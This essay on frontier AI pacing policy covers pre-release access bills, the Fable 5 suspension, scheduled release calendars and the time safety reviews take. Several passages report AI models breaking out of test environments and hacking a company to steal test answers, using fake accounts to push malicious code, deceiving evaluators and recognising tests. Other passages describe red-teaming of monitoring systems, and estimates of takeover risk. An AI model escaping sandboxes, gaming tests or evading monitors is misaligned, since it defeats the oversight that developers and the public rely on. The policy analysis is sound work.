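U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on July 21, 2026. It would require providers to give the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The access would include the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the software needed to run it. The agency could then run the model on its own machines and test it far more thoroughly than it could by sending questions to the company's servers. This would also create another copy of the model that could be stolen.

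The bill covers more kinds of danger than the executive order. It defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would work out how to test for this. Providers would have to register each frontier model before putting it on the market, though they could contest whether a model needs to be registered.

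Warner's bill requires the 21 days to pass before the provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" the model, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The heading of that section of the bill refers to public release, but selling a model to 20 selected customers is also commerce. On that reading, the 21 days would have to pass before the limited release. News reports about the executive order contain the same ambiguity, but the bill would write it into a law enforced with fines.

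The agency couldn't block a release. After testing, it would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", but the provider could ignore the guidance and release the model on day 22. The bill penalizes only a failure to give access in time, and the fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without that guidance.

This is an odd way to count, because the provider doesn't control when the guidance arrives. A company that gave access late could keep accumulating fines while it waited for the agency to finish the guidance, though it would have owed nothing had it given access on time, even if the agency never issued any.

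The fine may not deter the largest companies. A developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue, the level at which the FRONTIER Act's strictest audit rules begin, takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the minimum daily fine would be less than one percent of its revenue. If it skipped the window and sold the model for 49 days, it would owe at least $4.9 million. A court could impose more, since the bill sets no maximum. But a developer facing only the minimum could choose to pay it if being three weeks ahead of a competitor is worth more.

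Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and handing it over. A provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has already released.

PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026), a legislative tracker, lists the bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner's second bill, in September, had a 45-day window, and opponents blocked it in the Senate. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a window of up to 30 days, the same maximum as the executive order.

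### Fable 5: 18 days without a procedure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government therefore had something close to an access window before the release.

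Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. Its researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

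The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Customers who had built the models into their software had to find every tool that called them and switch to something else. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observed that the order could also have locked out some of the people best able to fix the problem, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals.

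The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the model or take it down. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, while the government published no evidence. Based on what is public, Anthropic's account of the flaw is more convincing.

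The suspension ended in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

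The letter restricted access by nationality, but the fix was a better filter for all users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done about foreign nationals. Since the letter gave no details of the security concern, it set no condition that Anthropic could meet to end the suspension. Lutnick said afterwards that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The withdrawal of a model already on sale had turned into an approval review with no published standard and no deadline.

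| | Days | Clock | Who gets the model | Power to block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | Up to 30 | Back from planned release to trusted partners | Federal government | None in the order | None |
| **August framework, as Axios reported it** | 30 | Before release; exact date unclear | Officials from several agencies | None reported | None reported |
| **Warner's July bill** | At least 21 | Back from introduction into commerce | National Security Agency | None | At least $100,000 a day |
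| **Anthropic's June 30 promise** | No number | Before broad release | Chosen government partners | None | None |
| **Fable 5 directive** | None set; lasted 18 | From the letter, three days after release | Not an access rule | Yes, through an export licence | Export-control penalties |

The suspension lasted 18 days, which was shorter than Warner's window or the order's maximum, but nobody could predict how long it would last, and that was a bigger problem than its length. A developer that knows it must wait 21 days can plan its launch date around the wait, and its customers lose nothing they already had. Anthropic's customers lost a working product on a Friday evening and could not find out when it would return.

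R Street argues that foreign governments and companies also learned from the episode not to depend on American models, since Washington can cut them off without giving a reason. Anthropic objected that if a narrow flaw of this kind justified a recall, no developer could release anything, because no current safeguard stops every attempt to get around it. Lawyers also doubted that the rules the department used fit the case. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that one of them concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, not all foreigners.

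If the flaw had been as grave as Sacks described, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless, but that doesn't justify the government's secrecy. An emergency order can also have an end date. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the directive would have lapsed on Monday evening, June 15, unless the government had gone to court. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it could have lasted the full 18 days, but only if the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing on the evidence. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress would have to write standards and a defined process if the government meant to keep switching models on and off.

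The suspension also changed what "voluntary" cooperation meant for the next developer. While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. On the day the restrictions ended, Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised access to the model's safeguards, and Anthropic staff to help with testing. In July, when the voluntary framework still did not exist, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

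## Scheduled intervals between model generations

When the government suspended Fable 5, nobody outside the government knew when the suspension would end. A scheduled interval removes that uncertainty by fixing the dates before anyone trains the model. The developer, its competitors, its customers and the people who study its models all know how long the developer must wait between generations.

### Two years on a shared calendar

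*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes a single calendar for every company that wants to train at the frontier. Larger training runs are allowed from January 1, and approved models go on sale on December 31. Each company first registers a plan that describes how it expects its model to behave and what would make the company halt the training run. The regulator treats all models submitted by June 30 as arriving at the same time, and takes later ones in order of submission. To be approved, a model must pass the regulator's tests and behave as its developer predicted.

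Suppose the limit triples every year, and consider an imaginary company called Alder. In its first plan, Alder forecasts its model's test scores and commits to halting the run if the model tries to switch off its monitoring. It starts the run on January 1 and finishes in April, two months before its main rival. Neither company can sell its model before December 31, so Alder spends May and June on its own tests. From July the regulator runs its tests, some of which it may keep secret. The rival also gets limited access to Alder's model and can try to show it is unsafe, perhaps by testing it for a flaw the rival has already fixed in its own. Both models pass and go on sale on the same day.

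The next morning the limit triples and Alder starts its second run. Outside researchers spend the first half of the year studying the models that have just gone on sale and using what they learn to build new tests. With these tests, the regulator catches Alder's larger model deceiving its evaluators, and the rival's model fails too. Nothing new goes on sale that December, and Alder keeps selling its first model with few restrictions on how customers use it. The limit stays the same on January 1 and rises only after some company's model of the second size passes.

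If only Alder's model had failed, the limit would have risen anyway, and Alder would have lost sales to its rival. The loss would be temporary, because the regulator stops overseeing models of a given size once that size is two or three generations old. This protects a company from a regulator with a grudge, but it also means Alder could eventually build and sell an unreviewed model much like the one that deceived its evaluators. It doesn't protect companies from a regulator that rejects every model, because the generations then stop advancing and no further size becomes old enough to escape oversight.

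The dates also don't quite fit the plan's purpose of giving researchers time to study each size before anyone trains the next. If the limit rises every January 1, Alder's larger run starts the day after the smaller models go on sale. Researchers have six months to build tests before the larger models arrive for review, but no time to learn anything that might change how Alder sets up its run. Giving researchers access during the July-to-December review would help, and so would raising the limit every second year. *Rolling Thresholds* doesn't specify how often the limit should rise.

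### Why finishing early stops paying

When companies choose their own release dates, one can skip tests to finish a month before its rivals and have that month of sales to itself. Under a shared release date, a company that skips tests to finish in January sells its model on the same day as one that finishes in June. The companies still compete on the quality of their models, but they all have the same six months to work on them.

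A fixed review calendar removes the reward for finishing early but adds a penalty for missing the deadline. A company that expects to finish on July 7, just after the deadline, will miss the shared review and join the queue behind everyone else, so in June it has a strong reason to skip a week of testing.

A developer also still benefits from finishing early if it can use the model itself. The December approval is for commercial sale, and the plan has no rule against internal use before then. Alder's staff could therefore spend eight months using the model they finished in April to prepare its successor. One reader of the plan raised a more extreme case, in which a company finds an algorithm that does existing work with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power and might keep the model for its own use, never submitting it.

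### Small steps instead of one big one

Instead of jumping once a year, the limit could rise slightly every week or month, with each model given a fixed interval, say a year, between the start of training and the date of sale. A limit that triples in a year rises by about 2 percent a week or 10 percent a month. The fixed interval keeps the main benefit of the shared date, since a model that Alder starts on March 1 goes on sale the following March 1 whether the run took two months or six.

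The monthly version is better in some ways. A company that misses a start date waits only a month for the next, and the regulator's work is spread across the year. The tests should also fit the models more closely. Under the yearly calendar, the regulator judges each new model with tests based on approved models a third of its size. With monthly steps, and six months each for training and review, the newest approved model would be about 58 percent of the new model's size when the review starts and 91 percent when it ends. Researchers would still have had a full year with a model a third of the new model's size, as under the yearly calendar.

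The regulator would lose the chance to compare rival models side by side. It would have a bigger problem if a model failed. With a year between the start of training and the date of sale, companies would already be training or testing models of up to eleven larger sizes, the largest nearly three times the size of the failed one. The regulator could refuse to raise the limit further, but it would also have to halt runs it had already allowed. Under the yearly calendar, nobody has started a larger run when the regulator decides. Since the purpose is to understand one size before building the next, this is a good reason to accept the yearly jump, despite the rush in June.

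### The nine-month rule

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a rule to restrict the internal use of models, which a shared release date leaves unrestricted. The rule would prohibit using each model for AI research for perhaps nine months after its training, but would not limit the training or sale of new models.

If a model finishes training on January 1 and goes on sale in February, customers can use it straight away, but the developer's researchers can only use models that are at least nine months old, so they must wait until October. The developer can keep releasing models in the meantime, but any help a model gives in building its successors comes nine months later than it otherwise would. The rule therefore spaces out the generations of AI that do research, while customers may notice little more than slower improvement.

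Figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) suggest how much AI assistance researchers would lose under a scheduled interval. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't measure how much faster real training would be. But a nine-month rule in April 2026 would have left Anthropic's researchers with models of roughly Opus 4's generation.

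The rule has little effect when AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. Its effect grows as progress speeds up and the old model falls further behind. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than the group's proposal to limit research computing while models are less capable, and slower progress once they are very capable. The group adds that people who doubt AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to object, because the rule would hardly matter if they are right.

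The rule also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals instead of its developers'. During those nine months, outside users and testers might discover that something is wrong with the model.

Enforcement would be harder than checking a date, because auditors would have to judge whether a model was helping with AI research, which is difficult when the task is ordinary programming. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to get around. Without the exemptions, people trying to make the newest model safe would have to work with older models.

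### Limiting computing power or risk instead

The nine-month rule is one of four options in the AI Futures Project's proposal. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until a rule that lets training resume is ready.

Another option is to require a company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. It could still do capabilities research with that share, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group would start with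 a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

The group would ban companies from training on data from their customers' use of the models or paying another firm to generate training data with them, since either could be used to get around the division. It recommends choosing either these minimums or the nine-month rule. The minimums slow progress even when the newest model is no better at research than the old one. They are also harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes, because auditors can count computing hours.

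In principle, the group prefers a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that danger below a set level. A company that made its models safer could move faster. By comparison, the nine-month rule and the minimums both gain too much of their extra time before models become dangerous and too little afterwards. But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them to soften it, and a hostile government could abuse it.

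The AI Futures Project's example of such a limit is roughly 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It assumes that there are three companies, that getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, and that regulation could lower the total chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A 1 percent monthly risk at each of three companies for 18 months gives a total risk of about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent assumed. But the regulation is supposed to slow companies down. If the same progress took 30 months, a 1 percent limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit slightly below 0.6 percent.

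In November the group published a more specific version of the computing option, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean would have companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the disclosures, and then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company starts out using 64 percent of its computing power for that research and 19 percent to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research make progress ever faster. They don't expect that year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable system.

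Larsen and Dean also argue that almost any rule for slowing AI development needs verified disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the rule on computers it hadn't reported. The nine-month rule would need them too, since a developer could use its newest model for research on hidden machines while running only older models on the machines it reported.

### When a failed test starts the wait

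A scheduled interval makes every developer wait, even if nobody has found anything wrong. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) instead proposes that developers pause only if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

In the scheme Alaga and Schuett describe, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear about the failure and take the same steps with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. The wait has no set length, because work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one it failed. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme,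 which differ mainly in who has the power to make developers stop.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| **Pausing agreement** | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
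| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Legal requirement** | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because one developer that keeps going might be enough to cause severe harm. An agreement with penalties is stronger, but a company could pay the penalty and continue, and a pact between competitors might break antitrust law. A single auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and would have less reason than a developer to be lenient. They think the auditor version comes closest to being both useful and achievable, though a pause could cost developers billions of dollars, and they may not want to give one organisation the power to make them pause. In the long run they favour a legal requirement, the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision.

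In every version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the wait starts only if tests find the danger. They leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. A fixed schedule depends less on the tests, because researchers get time to study each generation even when every model passes. But it also delays safe models, and it can't respond to a danger discovered between scheduled dates. The two approaches could be combined, with a schedule setting the normal pace and a failed test stopping work between dates.

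An incident in July 2026 would have been a hard case for coordinated pausing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model broke out of an internal test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI deactivated the research model and cut off its researchers' access to it. If the escape had counted as a failed test, coordinated pausing would also have required OpenAI to stop work on similar models and restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Anthropic and Google would then have had to decide which of their own models were similar enough to stop.

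### What the appeals of 2026 asked for

By the summer of 2026, many people in AI had begun to talk about "pacing", or controlling the speed of AI development without halting it. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to carry it out. Three prominent appeals that year left those details open, and none named an interval.

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not promise to stop alone, and argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which company was ahead. A meaningful pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It would also need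 rules for what starts and ends it, and for who judges whether those conditions are met. Anthropic offered to research such a system and organise discussions about it.

Employees of several leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on July 28. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by August 2, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

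Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) cites an early count that put the letter's signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, though they included several chief scientists. Mowshowitz argues that the letter's request was deliberately narrow, so that people who disagreed about whether to slow down yet could still agree to prepare for it. The article also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter badly understated the danger.

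On September 3, five state legislators called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They included Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had written their states' AI safety laws. The laboratories would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Wiener's office, described the goal as pacing development until safety research catches up. The legislators did not propose a test for when it had caught up. They said the agreement should not replace government action, and their statement imposed no legal duty on anyone.

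Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond Anthropic's June position and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection to self-policing also applies to the legislators' framework, because the companies would write the terms of the agreement even though outsiders would check compliance.

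## Safety testing and safety cases: the time they take

The legislators who wanted AI development paced until safety research catches up didn't say how long that might take, but dates published by developers and outside evaluators in 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea. Two outside teams each spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, and reviews of a developer's safety argument typically came out one to three months after the argument. Some of the most important questions were still unresolved when the testing and reviews ended.

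### Measuring what a model can do

Testing usually starts with capability evaluations, sets of tasks such as breaking into a simulated network or finishing a research project without help. Evaluators mainly want to find the upper limit of what the model can do, because if it can't do something dangerous even with good tools and repeated attempts, they don't need to test whether it would.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, couldn't find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities. Before the model's release in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a set kept small to get a quick answer. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully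 and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

More days with the same 38 tasks wouldn't have helped METR much. It needed harder tasks, which take skilled people a long time to write, but they can do most of that writing before the model exists. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had also reached the top of its best task-based tests.

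### Red-teaming

METR's *Updates* describe two red-teaming exercises that each took three weeks. In the first, published in March 2026, one METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to the developers.

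Three weeks is also the length of the window in Senator Warner's July bill. The comparison is loose, because these testers attacked a company's monitoring and not a new model. But if one or two people can find new vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably more to find, and a larger team would find them sooner. The bill's window would also close just as the testers reported their findings, leaving no time to fix the problems.

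Red-teaming has no natural end, because testers can't rule out that they missed something. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch missed the method that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch. Testers can still usefully report how hard they looked.

Testers also need somewhere safe to work. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests then, but no longer is. A sealed network keeps the model off the internet, but building one takes time, and a crude imitation of real systems makes it easier for the model to recognise the test.

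### Repair and retesting

The time a repair takes depends on what is broken. Anthropic took less than 18 days to train the filter that allowed it to resume selling Fable 5. A filter sits outside the model, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model.

Faults in the model's own behaviour last longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins of the summer of 2026 partly to weak operational security and partly to two such faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both in the system cards (safety documents) that it published with earlier models, so it had known about them for at least one generation and hadn't trained them out.

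A developer also has to find out how far a problem extends. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during a partner's tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. On September 9 the company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had found nothing else as serious.

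That took 41 days from the first disclosure. Computing power made it possible to search so many transcripts, but the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months, surfaced because outsiders were about to look at the records.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI planned to delay the release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, covers training and research but gives no release dates.

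OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while researchers used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many other jobs involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

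Two weeks was enough for the first hold because the work was mostly engineering. Staff hardened and red-teamed the research environments and extended the monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and this overhead continues after the pause ends.

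The new security rules also delayed safety research. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first, so some of those jobs had evidently been waiting too. A legal hold on training could cause similar delays unless its drafters exempted the experiments that safety researchers need.

By September 1, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI had decided to restrict Astra's advanced hacking features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The company seems to have dealt with its uncertainty by limiting who could use the dangerous features, which is much quicker than proving them harmless. It has not published what evidence of good behaviour would let the largest training run begin, so outsiders can't tell whether the hold on that run ended because OpenAI got that evidence.

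OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety checks, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI couldn't have restricted the model after releasing it.

### Outside review

An outside reviewer reads the developer's argument, asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether the conclusion follows. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. The report was dated February 11. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR published its review of the original on March 12, 29 days after the original's date. Much of such a review is correspondence, so its speed depends on how quickly the developer replies.

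The first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk from the models in use that summer to be very low. It was published on October 28, the same day as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but by then Claude Opus 4, one of the models covered, had been out for about five months.

Reviewers sometimes disagree with the developer. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

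METR has also tried assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a company a much more promising way to assess risks from misalignment than examining a single model at its public release. Reviewers who already know a company's systems can concentrate on what is new in the next model, whereas new reviewers have to learn those systems within the access window.

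### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and supports each with evidence. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company in the calendar example, wants to sell a model that can work on software for hours without supervision.

| | Statement | Evidence | Weakness |
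|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Customers can use the model on Alder's servers with very little risk that it breaks into other people's systems | The three sub-claims | Depends on all three |
| **Sub-claim 1** | Customers can't easily make it hack for them | Red-teamers found two ways past the filters in three weeks; Alder fixed both, and retesting found no others | The retest lasted only a week |
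| **Sub-claim 2** | It almost never attacks a system on its own | No attacks in 200 long test runs | In 60 runs, the model wrote that it was probably in a test |
| **Sub-claim 3** | Monitoring stops most attacks that do start | Monitors caught 90 of 100 staged attacks | Real attacks may be harder to spot |

The second sub-claim would stop the release. The 60 runs in which the model identified the test are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, which leaves 140. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, or 2.1 percent for 140 runs. If the monitors miss a tenth of attacks and customers start 10,000 long runs a day, as many as 21 attacks a day could get past them. The real number may well be zero, but Alder hasn't shown that.

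Alder would need 300,000 clean runs to lower the ceiling to one unstopped attack every 100 days. At two hours each, the runs would take 25 days with 1,000 running at once, or two and a half days with 10,000. More computing power can therefore shorten the testing, but only if the runs count as evidence. The model may also have recognised the test in some of the other 140 runs without writing anything about it. If so, Alder could finish all 300,000 runs and still not know how the model behaves outside a test.

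Real safety cases have the same structure but are much longer. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the sec­ond of these claims in four ways, including with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour. It also lists limitations, such as that the models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The report is 186 pages long and came out on August 14, 30 days after the July 15 date of the models that METR later assessed. A first safety case would presumably take longer, since Anthropic could reuse parts of earlier reports.

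### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In February it had called the risk "very low". METR responded on October 20 with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

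Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. So they could not establish whether the models were misaligned, or whether the safeguards would hold if they were.

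A safety argument based on a model's limited capability gets weaker with each successor. Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos, and then Opus 5.5, in the 67 days between its report and the review. The review's main reason for reassurance might still have applied to those models, but someone would have had to check whether it did.

A 30-day window would have closed long before the review appeared, but a team that had set the time aside could probably have finished within it, because a lightweight review of one document can't have needed 67 days of continuous work. The evidence in the report under review still couldn't have settled the question, so access to Anthropic's staff and internal records would have mattered more than extra days.

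METR got much of that access soon afterwards. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this assessment 113 days after July 15.

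Even with that much access, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

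| Work | Dates in 2026 | Elapsed days | What probably limited the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning** | Ended by August 18 | 14 | Engineering |
| **Red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring** | Published March 26 | 21 | One person |
| **Red-teaming of OpenAI's monitoring** | Published October 22 | 21 | Two people |
| **METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report** | February 11 to March 12 | 29 | Answers from Anthropic |
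| **Anthropic's search for more break-ins** | July 30 to September 9 | 41 | Incomplete records, then computing |
| **METR's review on misalignment** | August 14 to October 20 | 67 | Access to evidence |
| **Anthropic's analysis of the UK tests** | August 4 to October 23 | 80 | Ambiguous evidence |
| **METR's review on automated research** | August 14 to November 5 | 83 | Access, then interpretation |
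| **METR's assessment of four companies** | February 16 to May 19 | 92 | Access to four companies |

Most of these figures are the number of days between two public dates, which is how long the public waited for an answer. They include time the reviewers spent on other work and may leave out work they did before the first date, so they are only a rough measure of how much work the answer took.

### When more time doesn't help

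The UK tests are the best evidence against the idea that a longer hold makes a model safer. After Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each investigated. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models had recognised that they were in a test. By then, 80 days had passed since the institute's first report. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced more results that fit both explanations.

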